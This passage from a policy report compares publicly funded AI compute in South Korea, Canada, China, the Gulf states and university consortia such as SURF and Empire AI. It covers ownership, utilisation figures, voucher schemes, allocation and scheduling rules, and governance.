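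The South Korean government used about 1.46 trillion won from its 2025 budget to buy some 13,000 Nvidia GPUs. Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao install and operate them, but the state owns them. The public therefore bears the cost if the chips are idle or lose value, whereas in India the providers bore it. But the government can assign the chips to researchers and companies without competing for them with the operators' other customers.

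The ministry also runs a contest to build national AI models, with state-funded GPUs for teams that need them. It chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, and planned to eliminate some of them at regular reviews. In January 2026 it removed NC AI and Naver Cloud after a review that combined benchmark tests, expert judgement and user trials. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model, which broke the contest's rule that teams develop their models independently. The three remaining teams, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, published the weights of their first-round models. The ministry then reopened the contest for another team and chose the start-up Motif Technologies.

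The contest sets clearer obligations than India's awards, because a team that fails a review loses its support. But a rule against foreign components can penalise good engineering, because building on an open-weight model is often the cheapest way to make a useful product. A ban makes sense only if the country values being able to build every part itself.

### Canada: a larger subsidy for domestic compute

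Canada's C$2 billion compute strategy, announced in 2024, set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and C$300 million for a fund to help smaller firms pay for compute. The government promised up to C$240 million of the C$2 billion to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to buy capacity in a new data centre in Canada. In November 2025 the federal budget added about C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. All these figures are spending limits or plans, which are the weakest grade of evidence.

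The fund for smaller firms is the closest equivalent to India's scheme, but recipients choose their own cloud provider. The innovation department selects the projects. Under terms published in 2025, the fund covers up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian compute and up to half the cost of foreign compute. At the maximum rates, a firm with a C$300,000 bill would pay C$100,000 with a Canadian provider and C$150,000 with a foreign one. A Canadian provider could therefore charge up to 50% more than a foreign competitor before the foreign one became cheaper for the firm. That should help Canadian providers grow, but it also lets them keep part of the subsidy by raising their prices.

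## What have China's state-built data centres and the Gulf's state-owned AI companies delivered?

The governments of China and the Gulf states help decide where data centres go, own many of the companies that run them and pay for much of the construction. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to industry ministry figures in Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100s. The total includes private clouds such as Alibaba's as well as state-owned centres.

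### China's hubs and city computing centres

In February 2022, China announced "East Data, West Computing", a plan to process data from the crowded east in western regions with cheap land and plentiful wind and solar power. The plan has eight regional hubs and ten large clusters of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares it to the national projects that carry water, electricity and gas across the country.

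The hubs are part of a wider "national integrated computing power network", which is meant to send each job to a centre with suitable free chips. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that the network moves the data and the task because compute can't travel like electricity. Software has to find centres with spare capacity, match the job to a type of chip, a deadline and a budget, and send the data over a fast link. Some jobs, such as remote surgery, can't wait for a free slot the way model training can.

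The eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI compute in March 2026. Only four of them are remote, according to Irene and Nick's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, so the 80% share doesn't mean that compute has moved west. The other four surround Beijing, Shanghai, the southern cities around Guangzhou, and Chengdu and Chongqing. In June 2026 the east had 55.9% of AI compute and the west 32.6%, according to Guo's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026).

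Cities and even counties also built their own AI computing centres. Saige Dadao's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article from a Chinese business account, reports that over 500 AI centres of all kinds were in use by June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. One county in Shandong had planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre (about $220 million).

Guo, who works at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, divides the market by operator. The three national telecoms companies have 28%, public cloud companies 25% and specialist compute providers 22%, which leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. These local platforms are among the least used, while the telecoms companies, which are also state-controlled, are profitable overall. State ownership alone therefore can't explain the idle chips. The telecoms companies probably benefit from already having customers across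 the country before they build.

### What the utilisation figures measure

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a "utilization rate" of 71.4% for Chinese computing facilities in June 2026. The Chinese-language report of the same press conference, Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), shows that the ministry measured the share of racks that contain equipment, whether or not that equipment is switched on.

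The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, produced a more useful figure by counting GPU-hours. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that, by CAICT's count, AI centres offered about 3.8 billion GPU-hours in 2025 and users took 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. This count probably covers only part of the national stock, perhaps the centres that rent chips to others. About 430,000 chips could supply 3.8 billion hours in a year, but the ministry's growth figures imply that China had the equivalent of almost 800,000 H100s by mid-2025. The actual number of chips should be higher still, because most Chinese chips are slower than an H100.

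Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put average GPU utilisation below 30%, using a different method. He estimated that chips deliver 60% of their rated performance when they run and carry only half of a full load:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

By Zhang's own numbers, about half the capacity is idle. Huxiu's conclusion that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on AI compute pays for idle chips overstates the waste, because even well-run clusters fall far short of their rated speed. Tencent competes for customers with the centres Zhang was criticising. Inspur, which makes servers, reached a similar average utilisation figure of 30%, but the Chinese articles that quote it give no method.

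The most widely repeated figure for unused computing capacity in China, up to 80%, is also the weakest. In March 2025, AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) took it from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which cited Chinese news reports about newly built computing resources. JPMorgan later reported an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that the 80% figure mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres, which store files and host websites.

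Utilisation also varies widely between operators. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of its cloud GPUs were idle. Guo reports that the best centres with around a thousand chips reach 60–85% utilisation, while most state-owned and western ones of that size reach only 25–45%. So the surplus is mainly in local centres and lesser-known chips, and companies that need the best hardware still can't get enough of it.

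### Why chips stand idle

Distance from customers is the usual explanation for why so many chips in western China are idle, but it can't be the only one. By Guo's figures, the west has almost a third of the capacity but only 11% of the demand, while the east has 74% of the demand. Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai. That is too slow for self-driving cars, but it hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer, and it matters even less for training.

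The type of chip seems at least as important. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full, according to Guo, while many with lesser-known Chinese brands have few customers. Developers have built most of their software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting a model to another brand takes time and may fail. A network that combines several brands also loses much of its efficiency. US export controls worsen the problem by keeping the most popular chips scarce.

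Some centres are badly run. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) describes a project whose staff didn't understand the chips' software. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer sent its own engineers, then rose above 80%. If that case is typical, hiring better operators would bring some idle chips into use faster than finding new customers.

Local officials had little reason to think about customers before building. Saige Dadao reports that their superiors judged them on investment, number of racks and total computing speed, while the companies they hoped to attract cared about the cost per hour and per answer. Guo compares this to a property developer who finishes a building and then waits for tenants. Demand also shifted from training new models towards running existing ones during construction. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the government institute CAICT, singled out centres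 led by local governments and state platforms as the ones that most needed to become more useful.

### Vouchers, building limits and central scheduling

President Xi Jinping publicly criticised the building boom, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" The central government then restated its target of 60% utilisation and said that cities whose data centres run below 50% utilisation should not build new large ones, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. From November 2025 it cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

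Local governments use vouchers to increase demand. Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* sets out how one scheme works:

1. A company or other organisation based in the area rents GPUs from a supplier with which it has no ownership ties.
2. It pays the bill and uses the GPUs to train or run AI.
3. It applies with its contract, invoices and proof of payment.
4. The area refunds up to 30% of the GPU cost, with a limit of 20 million yuan per organisation per year.

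The annual budget of 100 million yuan can fund refunds on about 333 million yuan of rentals, but five companies claiming the maximum would use it all. Because users must pay before receiving a refund, the scheme does little for a laboratory with no money for cloud compute. The ban on related suppliers is sensible because a company could otherwise inflate its subsidiary's prices to collect a larger refund.

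Shanghai now also offers vouchers for using other companies' models and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The Strategist notes that richer cities tend to offer more generous vouchers, which may draw customers further away from western China. Economic Daily recommends giving vouchers to users of existing centres instead of subsidising builders, and approving new centres only after customers have committed to them.

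Central scheduling has made less progress. By June 2026 a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, monitored 1,370 exaflops, or about 72% of China's AI compute, according to People's Daily. Gao and Xiang reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) that the national platform covered 1,450 of 2,450 exaflops, or 59%, by the end of July. New capacity therefore seems to have grown faster than the government could connect it.

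Platforms also can't necessarily send work to the centres they monitor. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how centres should share revenue. Economic Daily reports that owners have no trusted way to measure and bill for jobs that move between their systems. In its *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting public compute, the industry ministry aims for basic nationwide interconnection by 2028. The ministry also began a separate campaign in April 2026, promising small firms access through computing "banks" and "supermarkets", according to The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026).

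### Whether use rose in 2026

The amount of compute in use almost certainly rose. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue from AI compute services grew by 130% and China Telecom's by 95%, according to Guo. But national capacity grew faster, by 177% in the year to June, so the share of capacity in use may have fallen. This comparison is uncertain because prices also affect revenue and two companies can't represent the whole country.

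Official figures don't settle the question. In late 2026, Guo and Economic Daily were still quoting 36.8%, which is a figure for 2025. The ministry's 71.4% of racks filled is higher than the 63% in TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs*, but the 63% dates from 2024 and covers only the hubs. CAICT could provide a clear answer by repeating its GPU-hour count for 2026.

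### Who owns the Gulf's AI companies, and whom they serve

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and develop Arabic AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. In October 2025, the state oil company Aramco agreed in outline to buy a significant minority stake, which would keep Humain under state control.

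G42, in Abu Dhabi, is partly owned by Mubadala, a state fund, but its shareholders also include Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American investment firm. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 helped found in 2024. MGX invests in AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI and in data centres, many of them in the United States, so its spending doesn't necessarily give people in the Emirates any compute.

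Humain and G42's largest announced customers are American. Humain plans a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI and a separate project with Amazon. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, as the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. These are export businesses, like the Gulf's oil industry, though their owners also call them sovereign AI.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare sovereign AI deals with the concessions under which Western companies once controlled Middle Eastern oil. They warn that suppliers can define sovereignty to suit themselves, and recommend measuring how much technology a country actually gains. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a local resource while AI companies offer to supply one. But their test is useful for the Gulf,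 because local engineers who had learned to build and run these sites would keep those skills if OpenAI or xAI left, while a landlord would have to find a new tenant.

### American conditions on Gulf chips

Humain and G42 need US permission to buy advanced Nvidia chips. US officials mainly fear that China could obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42 began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024, and Humain's chief executive has promised not to buy from Huawei.

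In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for the Abu Dhabi campus. Press reports said it could allow the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Emirates also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

The first large approvals for the companies themselves were much smaller. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell these out in its announcement. Each GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of almost 90,000 H100s, over three times the size of JUPITER.

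Even so, 35,000 of these chips, together with the rest of their servers, need only about 70 megawatts. That is less than 4% of the 1.9 gigawatts Humain plans by 2030, and about 1.4% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. American operators can obtain their own licences, so the campus doesn't depend only on G42's share.

Much less was running at the end of 2025. Microsoft had chips equal to 21,500 A100s, or about 6,700 H100s, in the Emirates, and licences for almost three times that number in addition. Microsoft, not G42, owns those chips. Stargate UAE planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026, and Humain its first sites early that year. By early 2026, neither Humain nor G42 had published a regular count of chips in use, so their plans are much better documented than their results.

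### What local researchers and the public get

Nagar and Eaves count Chinese universities among the national network's intended users, but the universities generally pay for computing time. Vouchers reduce the price for eligible users, whereas an AIRR award makes the time free. Some of Huawei's Pangu models were trained on Pengcheng Laboratory's supercomputers.

Researchers in the Gulf mostly rely on universities and partnerships for computing power. In 2023, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained Jais, an open-weight Arabic model, on a machine that the chip company Cerebras had built for G42 in California. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia has its own supercomputer, Shaheen III, with 2,800 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. By early 2026, neither Humain nor G42 had opened an application process like NAIRR's.

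The Saudi public can use Humain Chat, an Arabic chatbot that Humain launched in August 2025. It may be valuable to people whom English-language products serve badly, but using it doesn't let them choose what the company trains next.

### Speed, cheap power and who pays for mistakes

The best argument for state direction is speed. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large data centre when the government chose it as a hub in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 exaflops of computing capacity, according to People's Daily. If that is a 16-bit figure, Qingyang had already reached the capacity Britain plans for the whole of AIRR by 2030.

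A state can also plan power and compute together. In May 2026, a 500-megawatt solar farm began directly supplying a data centre in Ningxia, supplemented by wind power. The solar farm's expected output averages about 110 megawatts over a year, and the site needs other power at night. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China's new five-year plan links compute to the electricity system much more explicitly than the last one did. Linking them could put surplus wind and solar power to use.

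Cheap power saves less money than planners assumed. The Strategist gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for western solar power and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so moving it west saves at most about 0.34 yuan (5 cents) per hour, or 2% of the March 2026 rental price. The saving is larger for less efficient Chinese chips, but it is quickly lost when chips sit idle.

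China's planners have also been better at meeting targets for construction than for use. A national plan translated by CSET aimed for 300 exaflops of computing by 2025, with 35%, or 105 exaflops, for AI. The official AI total at the end of that year was 1,590 exaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A change in the number format used to measure computing probably explains part of the difference. Many local centres remained far below the government's 60% utilisation target.

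Poorer regions bear much of the cost when there is too little demand. Irene and Nick cite a western city's data centre that cost over 30 million yuan a year to run, although fewer than half its racks were full and its installed servers were less than 30% used. Sixth Tone more optimistically compares idle centres to the spare fibre-optic cables that later proved useful to internet companies. But AI chips can lose most of their appeal within a few years, whereas fibre lasts for decades, so local governments need to find users soon to avoid a loss.

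### To whom the operators answer

| | Local state platform in China | Humain | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has final control | Local government | The Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince chairs | Shareholders and a board chaired by a senior royal |
| What the public can see | National totals; some voucher decisions | Announced deals and products | Announced deals and products |
| Formal role for users | None in the national schemes | None for researchers or the public | A board seat for Microsoft, an investor and customer |

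China publishes more than the Gulf companies do, but mostly as totals. Taxpayers in a western city can look up the country's total exaflops, but not how often their local centre's chips run. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026) is more open about its vouchers. It publishes proposed payments, investigates objections and requires the province to review the scheme's results. These rules cover who gets the subsidy but don't extend to how time on state-owned machines is allocated.

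In the Gulf, the US government and large customers have more formal influence than local users. The US government can demand reports and refuse further chips, and Microsoft can question G42's managers at board meetings. Saudi and Emirati researchers have no comparable power, even though the sites belong to companies controlled by or close to their own governments. Chinese local governments face fewer American conditions when they buy Chinese chips, but the users of their data centres have no vote either, so state ownership can just move control from a few companies to a few officials.

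## Have universities and other users succeeded in owning compute together?

In a compute cooperative, the members own the organisation, vote on how to run it, share its costs and divide its machine time. Universities have shared computers for decades, but few of their organisations meet all four conditions. Governments usually pay for the largest machines and sometimes keep control of them.

| | What the members own | Who governs | Who pays for the machines | How users get time |
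|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, Netherlands | The cooperative, which runs the Snellius supercomputer | The members, through a council | Mainly the state | Researchers apply individually |
| Cineca, Italy | The consortium, but not its largest machine | Universities, ministries and research bodies | The EU and Italy | European and Italian peer review |
| Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center | A shared building, and each university's own computers | The universities | Each university | Each university decides for its own computers |
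| Empire AI, New York | Nothing directly, since it is a nonprofit corporation | A board with a majority from member institutions | The state, donors and members | Equal shares, which each institution divides |
| National Research Platform, US | The servers that each institution contributes | A project team led by the University of California San Diego | Institutions and NSF | Owners can keep priority, and others use spare capacity |

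### Sharing an operator, a building or spare servers

Four Italian universities founded Cineca in 1969 to share a computer. About 70 universities now belong to it, along with ministries and research institutes. The members own the consortium, but the largest machine it runs, Leonardo, belongs to EuroHPC, and European and Italian reviewers allocate most of its computing time. Membership therefore gives a university influence over Cineca but doesn't guarantee it time on Leonardo.

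Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts opened the Massachusetts centre in 2012. They save money by sharing the building, power and cooling, but each buys its own computers, which avoids arguments about machine time. Poorer members still have smaller machines. In 2025 the state committed $31 million towards AI computers at the site for wider use, which would bring the centre closer to a true cooperative.

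Institutions that join the National Research Platform connect servers they already own to a shared network, and software sends jobs to whichever servers are free. Internet2, a network organisation owned by US universities, says it is adding capacity through the equipment maker Cisco (Internet2, 2026). Joining is easy because members don't have to agree on a joint purchase. The arrangement suits many small jobs better than one large training run, and owners can withdraw their servers.

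### SURF: a cooperative that does much more than computing

SURF, which supplies the supercomputer for GPT-NL, comes closest to the definition. It is a cooperative association owned by its members, as the University of Twente explains. The "u.a." in its legal name, given in EOSC's *Coöperatie SURF u.a*, stands for excluded liability, so members don't have to cover its debts if it fails.

SURF says it had 121 members in 2024: 49 vocational colleges, 36 universities of applied sciences, 14 research universities, seven university medical centres and 15 other research organisations. Dutch law gives each member of a cooperative one vote by default, but a cooperative can give some members more votes or let delegates vote on members' behalf. SURF's members act through a council of representatives. If all 121 had one vote each, the vocational colleges would hold 40% of the votes and the research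 universities 12%, although the research universities need a supercomputer far more.

SURF avoids much of this conflict because its supercomputer, Snellius, is only one of its services. It also runs networks, helps members with security and negotiates software contracts, which it says have saved more than €200 million in licence costs. A college that never uses Snellius still has good reason to remain a member. A cooperative that offered only GPUs would have a harder time keeping such members.

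The members also don't pay for Snellius alone, because the Dutch state provides most of the money for national research computing. Researchers apply for time project by project instead of drawing on their university's share. NWO, the national research funder, reviews the largest requests. In 2024, requests for time on Snellius covered 992 projects in all kinds of science.

Snellius has 72 servers with four A100s each, according to National Competence Center Netherlands' *Competence Map*. A 2024 upgrade added 88 servers with four H100s each. Together, these servers provide roughly 440 H100-equivalents, about a twelfth of Isambard-AI. For larger jobs, Dutch researchers can apply for time on LUMI in Finland, and SURF handled 25 such requests in 2024.

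### Empire AI: who pays and who governs

New York's Empire AI is a newer attempt to provide compute jointly, and the only one of the five built specifically for AI. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in April 2024. CNYBJ, a business journal, reports that the consortium incorporated as a New York nonprofit and adopted bylaws. It has no shareholders, so the universities can control it through its board but can't sell a stake in it.

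Empire AI has ten members. The seven founders are the state and city university systems (SUNY and CUNY), Columbia, Cornell, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, New York University and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester joined in 2025. Empire AI's *Governance* lists nine directors from universities and the medical school, and five from outside. The chair is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg whose family foundation is one of the donors. The Simons Foundation and a state technology agency send observers.

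Board seats don't match membership exactly. SUNY and one of its campuses, the University at Buffalo, each have a director, while Rochester Institute of Technology has none on the list. The state also has more influence than its observer status suggests, because the governor appoints most of the trustees of both public university systems.

The original plan was for over $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *EmpireAI Supercomputer*. In 2025 Hochul proposed another $90 million of state capital, alongside $50 million from new members and $25 million of SUNY operating money over ten years, according to Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025). If all of this arrives, the state will have directly contributed about 65% of the total.

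Three institutions joined in the expansion, so their $50 million averages almost $17 million each. At the March 2026 rental price, that would buy about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly ten years of one institution's current share. Membership isn't an obvious bargain on the existing machines alone, but it becomes one if the consortium delivers Gamma, a third system that HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) projects will be at least five times as powerful as the first two combined.

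### How Empire AI divides its machine time

Empire AI runs two machines, Alpha and Beta. Robert Harrison, its interim executive director, set out how it shares them, and the process has four stages:

1. Empire AI converts machine time into "service units". An hour on one of Alpha's H100-class GPUs costs one unit, and an hour on one of Beta's newer B200s costs two. Storage also uses up units.
2. The machines supply about 6.3 million units a year. Each institution gets 700,000, enough to run 80 H100s constantly, according to Harrison (2025), in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta*.
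3. Each institution chooses its own projects and gives them units.
4. Software decides the order in which jobs run.

The figures imply nine shares for ten members. The Flatiron Institute is probably the member without a share, since University of Rochester's *Empire AI* (2025) doesn't list it among the institutions eligible for the 2025 call.

Harrison assumed that each institution would support 35 projects, which gives the average project 20,000 units a year, enough to run 2.3 H100s continuously. Harrison estimated that this would cost about $80,000 on Amazon's cloud. Columbia's projects can request only up to 2,000 units each at first, enough to run one H100 for 12 weeks, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. Columbia pays half of the $0.50 unit price, so an H100-hour costs its researchers about a tenth of the March 2026 rental price.

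Equal shares look fair between institutions, but they can be very unequal between researchers. HR&A counted 139 projects up to November 2025.

| Institution | Projects | Units per project if each institution divided 700,000 equally |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 34 | 20,600 |
| Cornell | 27 | 25,900 |
| SUNY | 22 | 31,800 |
| New York University | 16 | 43,800 |
| Rensselaer | 14 | 50,000 |
| CUNY | 11 | 63,600 |
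| Rochester | 9 | 77,800 |
| Mount Sinai | 6 | 116,700 |

A researcher at Mount Sinai could in theory receive more than five times as much compute as one at Columbia. The gap should narrow, since Rochester and Mount Sinai had only just begun to use Alpha. The machines also aren't yet certified to hold sensitive patient data, which is an obstacle for medical researchers.

Empire AI has changed its queueing rules as it learned how people used Alpha. At first, institutions took weekly turns having priority on 12 of Alpha's 13 servers, and the priority institution's jobs could interrupt other people's. The operators cut the reserved servers to six because most jobs needed only one server, according to Harrison's *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*. In September 2025 they replaced the weekly turns with "fair share" scheduling, which favours those who have used less of their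 share.

Alpha has since grown to 192 GPUs, and no institution can occupy more than 96 of them at once. Arias, in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*, gives the weights that determine a waiting job's priority. If each score runs from 0 to 1, as is standard in this scheduling software, the formula is:

Priority = 50,000 × fair-share score + 10,000 × waiting-time score + 5,000 × job-size score

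Suppose two jobs are the same size. A new job with a fair-share score of 0.8 gets 40,000 points. A job with a fair-share score of 0.3 and the maximum score for waiting gets 15,000 + 10,000 = 25,000 points, so the new job runs first. Projects that exhaust their units can still use idle chips through a free queue, but other jobs can interrupt their jobs. This keeps the machines busy without letting heavy users displace others.

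### What Empire AI has delivered so far

The Simons Foundation supplied Alpha, which opened in October 2024, only six months after the launch. Rochester told its researchers to expect Beta by December 2025, but it didn't come fully online until August 2026, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Beta cost $40 million and has 288 B200s. Alpha and Beta together have about 900 H100-equivalents at peak speed, twice as many as Snellius but only a sixth as many as Isambard-AI.

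The governor's office says Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training, but Rochester gave a figure of up to seven. Peak speeds support Rochester's figure, because Alpha started with 104 H100s and Beta's chips are together about as fast as 720. Beta is less than four times as fast as Alpha is now that Alpha has been enlarged. The governor also calls Beta the country's most powerful academic research computer, which is doubtful because the University of Florida's latest machine has about 500 chips of the same type.

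Demand seems healthy. The first call drew more than 100 responses, according to University at Buffalo (2024), and the governor's office reported over 300 projects waiting to use Beta. HR&A's count of more than 500 researchers includes whole project teams. None of these figures shows how many units people have used, though Empire AI tracks usage every month and could publish the figures.

HR&A also estimates that Empire AI could raise research productivity by $266 million a year, or $2.7 billion over ten years. The firm wrote the report for Friends of Empire AI, a supporters' group, when the first projects were at an early stage. The forecast assumes that the consortium could more than double researchers' productivity, so it gives little evidence of what Alpha achieved.

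Gamma is badly behind schedule. In October 2024 Hochul hoped to have its building ready within 18 months to two years. In August 2026 her office expected completion by the end of 2027. When Hochul broke ground that November, operation was expected to begin in late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). Negotiations between the partners may have contributed to the delay, since SUNY, which owns the site, authorised a ground lease to the consortium only in December 2025, according to Civic IQ's *SUNY Approves Ground Lease for Empire AI Research Center* (2025). But large building projects often run late, so joint ownership isn't necessarily to blame.

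New York State's *N.Y. Urban Development Corporation Act § 16-II* (2024) will require more disclosure from May 2027, when the state's development agency must start publishing an annual report on Empire AI's spending, partners and progress towards its goals. The report must also include the number of small businesses that have received access. That number may be close to zero, because users currently have to belong to a member institution unless the executive director makes an exception.

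### CalCompute and the new regional hubs

California has passed a law to plan a public cloud computing cluster for AI, but has not built it. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, creates a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, called CalCompute. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and four are technical experts. This gives workers and the public a larger role than they have on Empire AI's board.

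The consortium must recommend what to build, what it would cost, who should govern it and who should have access. The law favours placing CalCompute within the University of California. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, so the wide range of groups on it may not have a say in running CalCompute.

California's law didn't include money for the hardware. Even its planning provisions take effect only when the legislature funds them. After receiving a plan, the state would still have to find the money, choose a site and buy the chips. New York avoided part of this delay because a foundation provided a working machine and the University at Buffalo had space for it.

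Federal money may help other states. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme for regional AI hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists share computing resources. Hochul's office says Empire AI was the model, while NSF says it was responding to a White House science report. If all $100 million went on hardware, it would buy two and a half machines at Beta's price, together equivalent to about 1,800 H100s. Contributions from states and donors could pay for considerably more, but the programme has no results yet.

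### Why firms, workers and citizens rarely own AI compute

Cooperatives of firms, workers or citizens are much rarer, and none has become a well-known supplier of large-scale AI compute. The closest examples are small or specialised. Hostsharing, a German cooperative, runs web servers for its members. READ-COOP, a European cooperative of archives, universities and individuals, runs Transkribus, an AI service that reads historical handwriting. READ-COOP shows that members can own a useful AI service together, but the cooperative mostly provides finished software and doesn't rent out GPUs for training.

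The upfront cost is one reason. Beta cost about $139,000 per GPU, including its storage, network and other servers. If 100 small firms bought a similar machine together, each would pay $400,000 upfront, plus its share of electricity and staff. Universities can ask the state and donors for money, but a cooperative of start-ups would probably have to borrow, and lenders may not accept chips that age quickly as security.

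Ageing hardware also makes it hard to treat members fairly. Beta opened less than two years after Alpha, and each of its GPUs has about two and a half times the peak speed of Alpha's. A member that paid for the old machine could want a larger share of the new one, and a member that leaves will have lost much of the value of its stake. Users who rent compute avoid both problems.

Sharing works best when members need the machine at different times. Ten firms that each need 200 GPUs for a different month of the year could share a single cluster of 200, but if they all need it in the same month, each gets only 20. Competing firms also have to trust one another with confidential work and schedules. Investors can instead buy a cluster for the companies they back, as Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross did in 2023 when they bought more than 2,500 H100s. Their start-ups got access without having to raise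 the money or govern the machine.

### Empire AI against Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, and identified eight principles that these systems tended to share. Garrido-Merchán applies the same principles to AI. Empire AI is a useful test because it publishes so many of its rules. The evidence below comes mostly from the scheduling rules described above and from Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*.

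| Ostrom's principle | Empire AI's practice | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Lead researchers must work at a member institution and live in the US | Strong |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match what members contribute | Equal shares, despite very different needs and contributions | Partial |
| Users can help change the rules | Institutions have directors, but researchers elect nobody, and the terms can change without notice | Weak for researchers |
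| Monitoring that is accountable to users | Monthly reports and a live dashboard of usage | Strong |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | Gradual loss of access when units run out, but possible immediate suspension for breaking the terms | Partial |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A help desk, but no appeal process in the terms | Weak |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | An independent corporation, though one that relies on state money | Partial |
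| Smaller bodies nested within larger ones | Institutions choose projects within a common system | Strong |

The answer depends on who counts as a user. Empire AI looks fairly self-governing if the users are universities, whose representatives hold most of the board seats, but much less so if they are the researchers who run the jobs. Garrido-Merchán finds the same weakness in public compute more generally, which tends to monitor use well but leave eligibility and allocation to administrators. Garrido-Merchán's ratings are personal judgements, presented as a map of the field rather than a measurement.

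Ostrom's theory also fits computers imperfectly. Fishing grounds are hard to fence off, so users need rules to stop newcomers and neighbours from exhausting them. An operator can lock people out of a supercomputer with a password, and heavy use this year doesn't use up next year's supply. But computing time used by one researcher is unavailable to others, so Ostrom's principles still help in judging whether that time is divided fairly.

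### Votes or expert judgement

Many research computing centres rely on expert review, and there is a good argument for it. Specialists can tell whether a project's code will run on the machine and whether its request for hours is realistic. Voters might favour their own projects or split the time evenly. Because few academic projects need much compute, a majority could easily vote for a split that leaves too little time for any large project.

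Experts who allocate compute have biases too. The NSF workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that supercomputing centres tend to focus on large training runs. Small projects then face an approval process that is long relative to the compute time they need, and may queue so long that they miss conference deadlines. Rochester's committee favours Empire AI proposals with a plan for outside funding and expects teams to have significant computing experience. Those criteria reduce the risk of wasted compute time but also favour people who already have money and access.

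Voting takes time as well. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that collective decisions are costly and that cooperatives can be slow. SURF has a members' advisory committee for its services. In *Activities supporting research & education*, a presentation on SURF's work, van der Horst (2025) asks whether "more governance" would make the organisation less agile.

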